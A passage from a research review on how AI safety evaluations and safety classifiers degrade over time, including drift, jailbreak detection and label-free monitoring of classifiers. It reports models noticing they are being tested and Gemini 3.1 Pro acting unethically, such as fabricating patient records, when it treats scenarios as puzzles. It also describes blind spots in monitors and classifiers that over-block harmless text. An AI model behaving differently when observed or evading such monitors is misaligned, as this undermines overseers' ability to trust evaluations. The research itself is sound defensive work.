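Developers judge a model's safety largely by giving it invented scenarios, such as a chance to falsify records, and watching what it does. This works only if the model would do the same in real use. Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a long run of reinforcement learning during which the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

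The usual concern is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and so looks safer than it is. Gemini 3's reaction to current dates raises another concern, because a model can also suspect a test during real use. Suppose a model writes "this may be a test" in 20% of tests and 1% of real conversations (both figures are invented). The remark would be good evidence that the model can tell the two apart. If out-of-date knowledge raised the rate in real conversations to 20%, the remark would no longer provide that evidence, and researchers who read the model's reasoning would lose a useful signal.

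A model that mistakes real work for fiction may also act as if its actions had no consequences. Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In three sets of safety tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial as it did overall. It tended to behave well when it recognised a safety test, and worse when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

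In one of these scenarios, a clinic needs complete patient records before an audit, but some of the data is missing. A model that treated a real clinic's request as a puzzle might fill the gaps with invented data. The evidence for this is only a correlation, which doesn't show that the model's interpretation of the scenario caused its behaviour.

The risk may grow as a model ages. Developers run most safety tests around the time of release, when the training data is a few months old. A year later, the current date and ordinary news are further from anything in that data, and the model may be more likely to treat them as invented. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changes how safely a model behaves. Developers could start by repeating their safety tests with later dates and more recent news in the prompts.

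## Safety classifiers tuned on old traffic

Many AI products back up the main model's own refusals with a safety classifier, a second model that scores each prompt or reply and flags anything above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold by testing the classifier on past traffic. If harmful requests later become rarer, or people word them differently, the same threshold produces a different mix of errors.

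### What a flag means at different base rates

At any given threshold, a classifier has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful requests that it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless requests that it flags. Someone reviewing the flags also needs to know their precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate π, the share of all requests that are harmful:

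precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it would flag these numbers:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

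The classifier raises about 1,000 false alarms in every row because nearly all requests are harmless at every base rate. Only the number of harmful requests changes. A company that automatically suspended every flagged user would be wrong about one time in ten in the first row and nine times in ten in the last.

Judging a flag by the classifier's accuracy alone is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. AUROC, a common test score, can hide the problem because it measures only how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones and doesn't depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives examples in which precision varies more than tenfold while AUROC would stay the same. In one of them, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions.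 Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, its false positive rate must fall to 0.1% to keep precision at about that level.

A classifier's precision can also fall while attacks stay equally common, if the harmless traffic becomes harder to tell from attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks making up 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of the harmless cases that were hardest to tell from attacks. Those rates imply a precision of about 12% if all the harmless cases are ordinary and 4% if all of them are hard.

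### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, developers can correct a classifier's scores with Bayes' theorem, as in the earlier card-fraud example. A well-calibrated classifier's odds that a request is harmful are the prior odds in its training data times a likelihood ratio. A prior shift changes only the prior odds, so

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

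Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a request a score of 0.9. That score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful, based on prior odds of 1 to 1. If 1% of live requests are harmful, the prior odds are instead 1 to 99. The odds for this request then fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, so it is probably harmless. At this base rate, a request is more likely harmful than not only if its original score is above 0.99.

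*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives a version for any number of categories. It multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, 0.9 × 0.02 gives 0.018 for "harmful" and 0.1 × 1.98 gives 0.198 for "harmless", so the probability of "harmful" is again about 8% after rescaling. The derivation misstates its assumption. It holds P(Y|X) fixed, but then the old scores would still be right. The method needs P(X|Y), the mix of requests within each category, to stay fixed.

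The correction doesn't fix the classifier's own mistakes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size. If the score of 0.9 should have been 0.8, the corrected probability is 8.3% instead of 3.9%, and the odds are 2.25 times too high both before and after the correction. The correction helps developers choose a better threshold, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a harmful request that scored below most harmless ones still ranks below them.

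Developers need to know the new base rate as well, and few have the staff to label thousands of recent requests. They can estimate it from the share of requests that the classifier flags:

base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the classifier in the table flags 0.2% of requests, the base rate is about 0.1%. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a published method, Black Box Shift Estimation, that also works from a classifier's predictions without new labels. Such estimates are fragile, because if the false positive rate has risen unnoticed to 0.2%, the classifier could flag the same number of requests even if none were harmful.

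Covariate shift can make a safety classifier less accurate. Suppose a chatbot becomes popular with nurses, who often ask which doses of a medicine are dangerous. The right label for each question hasn't changed, but the classifier has seen few questions like these. *Shift Happens* points out that a perfect classifier would need no correction in this case, while an imperfect one can get worse. Its errors will differ between kinds of request, so multiplying all the odds by the same number can't fix them.

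Under concept shift, such as when a word acquires a new meaning, even an accurate old score predicts the new label poorly. New attack techniques also break the correction's assumption that harmful requests look the way they did in old traffic. If a new technique doubles the number of harmful requests but the classifier scores each new one at 0.01, the correction raises that score only to about 0.02.

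### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a language model past its safety training. The most reusable ones are wordings a user can combine with any harmful request. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 prompts containing such wordings and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In this report's terms, this is mostly covariate shift, because the researchers assume that the right label for a given prompt never changes.

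They then tried self-training, which needs no further human labels. At the end of each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts. The researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were all correct and trained a new version for the following week. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the average results over the whole period were:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed |
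|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.3% |

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each version of the classifier still detected most of the new variants, and training on those helped the next version detect variants slightly further from the originals.

Self-training worked much less well when the labels were less reliable or the detector could learn less from them. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. When they froze the underlying language model and retrained only a small classifier on top of it, self-training raised the share of missed jailbreaks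 from 3.6% to 4.4%, although correct labels would have cut it to 0.1%. Retraining on only the half of the data where the detector was least confident also removed the benefit.

Self-training failed when the attacks changed suddenly. The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that don't appear in the data. It caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only attacks that led to harmful replies.

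A second method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It starts from prompts that have already produced a harmful reply. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, and the system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies include at least five types of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak. The method tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. But it missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts at a false positive rate of 1%, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it mainly to flag new attacks for human analysts.

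The slow change in these data may not be typical. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from just 76 wordings, weighted by users' votes on a website that listed them, so each wording's popularity over time is partly simulated. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through could change it much faster than weekly updates could follow.

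The base rate is another reason for caution. Roughly one prompt in six in the data is a jailbreak. At that rate, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts the detector flags are jailbreaks. If only one live request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the flagged requests would be harmless, and the next version would learn from those wrong labels. Whether self-training would still work is unknown. Even if it cut misses from 4.2% to 0.3%, precision would rise only from 49% to 50%, because catching more jailbreaks does not reduce the number of harmless requests flagged.

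### New words and new meanings

Hate speech changes as language changes. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that an older hate-speech model's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer social media posts. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from other differences between the two collections of posts, such as how common hate speech is in each.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined how the performance of 20 models changed from year to year within one collection of 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Each model labelled the posts as hateful or not and was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Between the first year and the last, F1 on hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models, while F1 on harmless posts rose for 19. The researchers suggest that the models rely on old associations. "Gammon",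 for example, meant a kind of ham long before it also became a political insult.

Much of this pattern is probably a prior shift, because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, labelled practically every post harmless, so its F1 on harmless posts depends only on how common they are. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 29%. A falling base rate lowers precision, and F1 falls with it, even if a model catches as much as before. The same shares and the published F1 scores are enough to estimate the true and false positive rates of the other models:

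| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Hateful posts caught (estimate) | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 80%, 81% | 30%, 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75, 0.56 | 73%, 66% | 22%, 30% |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 48%, 48% | 43%, 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 7%, 8% |

Only FLAN-T5-xl seems to have caught a noticeably smaller share of hateful posts in 2022. Even that difference could be chance, because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts. The study is better evidence that a change in the prevalence of hateful posts can easily look like model ageing than that models get worse at recognising hateful language.

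The second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem by comparing pairs of sentences. In each of 341 pairs, one sentence uses an established word and the other replaces it with a word or meaning that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences mean the same thing, so they should get the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Some of these changes may be due to rewording in general rather than to the new words. Perspective API, a moderation service that many websites used, changed its label in only 2.9% of pairs and had the best F1 score on this test. A few models never changed a label, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same one.

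Performance on four standard hate-speech benchmarks didn't predict which models would do well on either experiment. The rank correlations were between −0.31 and 0.19, and with only 20 models, none was clearly different from zero. A developer who picks a classifier by its score on a fixed benchmark therefore learns little about how well it will handle new vocabulary.

*DriftGuard* reports another result that looks like ageing, though most of it may reflect a larger share of toxic comments in the newer sample. Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older comments from news websites and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, while a general alarm for changes in the text did not go off. However, the researchers had set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments, and it still caught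 84.5% of those in the 2017 sample.

Retraining on 800 recent comments, chosen because they were difficult for the classifier, raised the share of toxic comments caught to 87.8%. Retraining on a random, balanced selection of 800 raised it only to 85.0%. But judging by the published figures, toxic comments made up half of the sample used to test the first update and a third of the sample used to test the second, so it isn't clear that choosing difficult comments caused the larger gain.

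Some words gain a hateful meaning while keeping their harmless one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used language models, old newspapers and recent online posts to narrow more than 20,000 entries from lists of offensive words down to 19 such words. One is "snowflake", which appears 10,836 times in their American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,923 times in posts from 2001 to 2024. A classifier trained on the older uses might miss the insult, and one trained on recent political arguments might flag a weather report. The researchers suggest using the list to test classifiers for both mistakes, but they haven't yet done this.

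### Harmless requests that classifiers block

If a word stops being dangerous, an outdated classifier may keep blocking harmless requests that contain it. There is good evidence that classifiers overreact to alarming words, but very little on whether this gets worse as a classifier ages.

Alarming words can mislead a classifier. For example, one prompt in the XSTest test set asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained simple classifiers on XSTest and tested them on prompts from other sources. The classifiers flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

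Fixed word lists cause similar errors. Ali and colleagues found "India" in a widely used list of hate terms, although people almost always use the word harmlessly. They also built a system that suggests new hate terms from words that appear in similar contexts to known ones. They checked its suggestions by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. Updating a list automatically could therefore make a filter block more harmless posts.

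Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because members of a group use them among themselves to express pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts, so this result may overstate the problem in its intended setting. But across the three slurs, none of the other systems agreed with the majority much more often than chance.

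Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models, that reclaimed language doesn't break its rules. This lowered its average score for reclaimed uses by 0.13 and for hateful uses by 0.06. The model blocked fewer harmless posts, but partly because it became more lenient overall, which raises the risk of missing real abuse.

The acceptability of such words changes over time. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) describes how a slur against gay people was common in American entertainment in the early 2000s and became much less acceptable in the following decade. An insult aimed at women has become more acceptable and now appears in the names of restaurants and lip balms. The correct label is often unclear even at a single point in time, since annotators from the same community agreed only slightly more than chance on whether to report a post.

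None of this evidence shows that a classifier blocks more harmless text as it gets older. Piet and colleagues reported drift in the rate at which their jailbreak detector missed attacks. All 19 words in *HALTT* moved from harmless to derogatory, and Franzese and colleagues say they found none that moved the other way because their sources were old newspapers, which rarely printed insults. GPT-4o's estimated false positive rate on Reddit posts rose from 30% to 36%, which suggests more blocking, but the 2017 sample is too small to confirm it.

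Chance and Chang point out that researchers have paid less attention to this kind of error. Companies may also find it harder to notice, because a missed attack can cause visible harm, while a user whose harmless request is blocked may just give up. Self-training would make the problem worse, because a detector that wrongly flags a word would add requests containing it to its own training data as harmful, and the next version would learn the same mistake.

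### When the model behind a classifier changes

The only input to some safety classifiers is an embedding, a list of numbers that a larger language model has computed from the text. These classifiers need little compute of their own, because the larger model does most of the processing anyway. But if developers update the larger model, the same text produces different numbers.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that such updates can silently break a classifier. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then distorted the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifiers' average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%. A company that monitored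 only confidence might not notice the failure.

The researchers tested simulated updates, not real ones. They describe the distortion that caused the collapse as tiny, equivalent to rotating an embedding by about 1 degree, but their main type of distortion, random noise, rotates it by about 31 degrees. Their formula adds noise with a typical size of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The combined length of the noise is therefore 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the embedding's own length is 1. They also report a collapse after adding the same set of numbers to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it shifts every comment's score by nearly the same amount and should barely change the order of the scores, which determines the AUROC.

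Tests on real updates are much more reassuring. Tsatsos trained classifiers on the activations of four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on another model's output. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the classifiers' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

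A rotation of about 30 degrees can make a classifier useless in a simulation but do almost no harm in practice. Random noise moves each text in its own direction, which mixes safe and unsafe examples. Real training seems to move similar texts together, which keeps the two groups apart. If only the rotation mattered, a classifier would keep 87% of the separation between the groups at 30 degrees (the cosine of the angle). Tsatsos measured between 88% and 98% on the four reasoning models, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the classifiers ignore.

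The two studies also disagree about chat models. Sahoo and colleagues found that toxic and harmless comments were less clearly separated in a chat model than in a base model. Their chat model was also several times larger, so chat training may not be the cause. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found that classifiers trained directly on the chat models did slightly better than those trained on the base models.

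*Represented but misread* (2026) gives some further support to the more optimistic view. In six model families, classifiers trained to identify a text's authorship from a base model's activations lost little accuracy on the finished model, at least when they used activations from the text's own tokens.

However, all of these successors came from the same base model as the original. When a company replaces its model with one pretrained from scratch, the new model's activations may have nothing in common with the old model's. Earlier research that Tsatsos cites found that a similar kind of detector transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

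New prompts reduced the performance of Tsatsos's classifiers more than new models did. On the base models the classifiers were trained on, AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 for XSTest and between 0.67 and 0.84 for the prompts from other sources. The thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set.

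## Detecting that incoming requests have changed

A safety classifier gives every request a score, even when the score is wrong. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, no error message appears, because only a comparison with the correct labels would show the drop. People usually label requests by hand days or weeks later, if at all.

The share of requests that the classifier blocks doesn't reliably show whether incoming requests have changed. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out that harmful material looks like ordinary traffic when a classifier misses it. If a new kind of attack gets through every time, the number of blocked requests stays the same. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of change that don't require labels.

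### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. A monitor stores scores from a period of normal traffic as a reference and keeps a sliding window of the latest scores, such as the last 100. For every possible score x, it computes F(x), the share of scores at or below x, in each set. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

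D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 0.3 | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
| 0.9 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

If no other score has a larger gap, D is 0.25. The reference has to stay fixed, because updating it with new traffic would make a slow change hard to detect.

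Whether 0.25 should set off an alarm depends on how much D varies by chance. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used a threshold of 0.292 when the reference contained 100 scores and 0.187 when it contained 500. A D of 0.25 would therefore set off an alarm only with the larger reference.

Apart from chance variation, the KS statistic D can't be larger than the share of traffic that has changed. If harmful requests become ten times as common, going from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, D rises by at most 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a KS test on a window of 100 scores.

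*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting changes in sets of images. Running KS tests on a classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. This method detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones.

A real change may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set tilt slightly further to the right, but this made no real difference to the classifier. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes more generally that such tests ignore a model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

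### Comparing embeddings

Scores can stay the same while the requests change. If questions about medicines replace questions about cooking and the classifier scores them all at 0.02, a KS test on the scores will not detect the change. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect it because it compares the texts' embeddings.

MMD starts from a similarity between two embeddings, usually exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. Then

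MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the recent texts − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. If both sets came from the same traffic, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. To set a threshold, researchers can pool the texts from both sets, split them at random many times and compute MMD² for each split. If the original MMD² is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits, that suggests a real change.

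In Leong's tests, MMD detected the change in all 120 streams of prompts, using the first full window after it. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10% across four classifiers, though each rate comes from only 30 windows of harmless prompts. A test this sensitive to content would probably also react to the move from cooking to medicines, whether or not the classifier handles both well.

### Alarms that run continuously

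A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is fine to run once, but running it on 100 independent batches of normal traffic gives an over 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential betting tests avoid this problem.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain these tests in terms of a gambler who bets that the data has changed. In the simplest version, she starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that scores have gone up. After each score T, her wealth is multiplied by

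1 + λ(T − μ)

where μ is the average score in normal traffic and λ is the size of her bet, which she must choose before she sees the score. As long as the average is still μ, the game is fair and she can't expect to make money. A result known as Ville's inequality, which *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) states in this setting, then limits the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. An alarm that goes off at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long it runs.

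Suppose λ is 2, and one request in nine scores 0.9 while the rest score 0, so μ is 0.1. A high score multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.6 and a zero multiplies it by 0.8, so the average multiplier in normal traffic is 1. If high scores then rise to one in three, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 18 requests. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that adding up the differences from the average would also give a valid test, but betting can gather evidence faster.

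The gambler tends to lose money while the requests remain unchanged. After 100 normal requests she would typically have about 1/10,000 of her wealth left, and the same change would then take about 72 requests to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes how to remedy this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them succeeds. With so many tests, the 5% limit no longer applies to the whole system. Designers instead weigh the average time to a false alarm against the average delay in detecting a real change.

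The guarantee also assumes that μ is known exactly. In Leong's simulations, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. Given the same 500 scores, the KS test detected changes after 27.5 prompts on average, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The main reason to use a betting test is therefore its guarantee, which depends on how accurately μ is estimated.

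### Estimating a new base rate without labels

A rise in the share of cases a classifier flags can show how much more common those cases have become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. The model flagged about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January.

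The flagged patients are a mixture of sick people it caught and healthy people it flagged by mistake. If π is the share of patients who have pneumonia,

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the formula from the previous section, (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the pneumonia model catches 60% of sick patients and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy ones, which fits the roughly 0.1% of patients it flagged at the old rate. The estimate for January is then (5 − 0.04) / (60 − 0.04), or about 8.3%. Among 100,000 patients, about 8,270 would have pneumonia, and the model would flag about 4,960 of them and 37 healthy people. The true rate is well above the 5% flagged because the model misses many cases.

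Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the amount of data grows, even if the classifier is inaccurate, provided three conditions hold. X-rays of sick patients must look the way they did before, and so must X-rays of healthy patients. The training data must include every class that now occurs. The classifier must also flag sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones, since otherwise the formula divides by zero.

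A classifier that barely meets the last condition gives unreliable estimates. If it flags 30% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimated base rate by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the same problem for classifiers with many categories.

For safety classifiers, the condition most likely to fail is that harmful requests still look the same. A new attack lowers the true positive rate, so the formula underestimates how many harmful requests there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model that checked conversations for defects flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. Even with a working classifier, the estimate can fall below zero if, by chance, the classifier flags fewer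 requests than its false positive rate predicts, which can easily happen when harmful requests are rare.

Another method uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its flags. It corrects each probability for an assumed base rate, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that this requires reasonably accurate probabilities, an assumption that later papers rarely mention.

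### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong's study is the most detailed test of these alarms on safety classifiers. It covers two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones based on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each of 800 runs, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, while a KS test compared the last 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

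The five kinds of new prompt, nearly all based on harmful requests, were reworded requests, requests in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and requests ending in a computer-generated string designed to fool a classifier. Leong ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

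A run counted as a success if the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a separate stream of harmless prompts. This happened in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. The test never missed a change altogether. In the other 106 runs, it went off too early, on the harmless stream, or both. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It also depended on the classifier and the kind of prompt:

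| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Added strings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The harmless prompts in these runs all came from one dataset. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a mixture that also included ordinary chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. False alarms might be more common in real traffic, because Leong left out every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

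The changes were also unusually abrupt, since every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation where only some prompts were new, the KS test detected the change at least 80% of the time only once new prompts made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave very different results.

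The study's main limitation is that it measures whether an alarm detects a constructed change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. The prompts went from all harmless to nearly all harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped and set off the alarm. If a classifier gave a new attack the same low scores as harmless prompts, it would miss the attack completely and the alarm would not go off.

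The long texts illustrate the difference. Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so in 200 of the 300 texts the harmful passage never reached the classifier. Most of the prompts behind those alarms were therefore harmless in the part the classifier received. The jailbreaks also weren't in date order, so the study doesn't show how the alarms handle change over time.

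### Why reweighting collapsed

After an alarm, a company needs a way to keep using its classifier until people have labelled new data. Leong tried conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one and aims to include the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The method starts with labelled examples from normal traffic. For each one, it takes the probability the classifier gave to the right label and subtracts it from 1. Suppose 90% of the results are 0.7 or lower. For a new prompt, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives "harmless" 95%, the method keeps only that label. If the split is 60% to 40%, it keeps both and makes no decision. The labels it keeps will include the right one about 90% of the time, provided new prompts resemble the old examples.

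Under covariate shift, the system can restore the 90% by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight is the density ratio, which is how common that kind of prompt is now, divided by how common it was before. Leong estimated it by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an old prompt a 75% probability of being new, the prompt's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

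This reweighting failed for every classifier except DeBERTa because the embeddings contain so many numbers. Llama Guard's have 4,096 each, and Leong had only a few hundred examples. With more numbers than examples, a simple classifier can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the differences it uses are accidental. The classifiers therefore gave every old prompt a near-zero probability of being new, and its weight fell to 0.1, the minimum the software allowed. Because the old examples all had the same weight, the reweighting had almost no effect.

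A control test supports this explanation for Text-Moderation. Leong split harmless prompts into two random groups and trained the simple classifier to tell them apart. It was right on 94% of the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa's embeddings are the same size as Text-Moderation's.

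On reworded prompts, reweighting raised the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the right answer from 17.5% to 19%, and DeBERTa's from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers before estimating the weights helped the larger models. On jailbreaks, it raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%.

Those gains may be less useful than they look. A set that contains both labels always counts as correct, and Leong didn't measure how often the system kept both. In addition, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which violates the assumption that only the inputs have changed.

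### What labels and dates add

Some methods try to detect a model's errors directly, without new labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates slightly different versions of a model that all fit the old data, then raises an alarm if the versions disagree unusually often on new inputs. This method can ignore harmless changes, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data has changed.

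Sandoval and Topcu trained small classifiers on Llama Guard 3's activations to estimate the chance that each of its verdicts was wrong. They gradually added material from a category of harm that the classifiers had never seen, raising its share of traffic from zero towards 30%. An alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point roughly 400 items from the new category had arrived. Labelling some of the recent traffic and retraining the classifiers restored performance, within set tolerances, in 79 of the 100 runs. A change that left the estimated error rates the same could still go unnoticed.

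A small number of labels is enough to check such estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many that a model has guessed. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 recent verdicts and finds 4% of them wrong. People then check another 200, chosen at random, and find 7% wrong, while the language model finds 5% of the same 200 wrong. The corrected estimate is 4% + (7% − 5%), or 6%. The method raises an alarm when even a cautiously low estimate of the error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. It limits false alarms however inaccurate the language model's guesses are.

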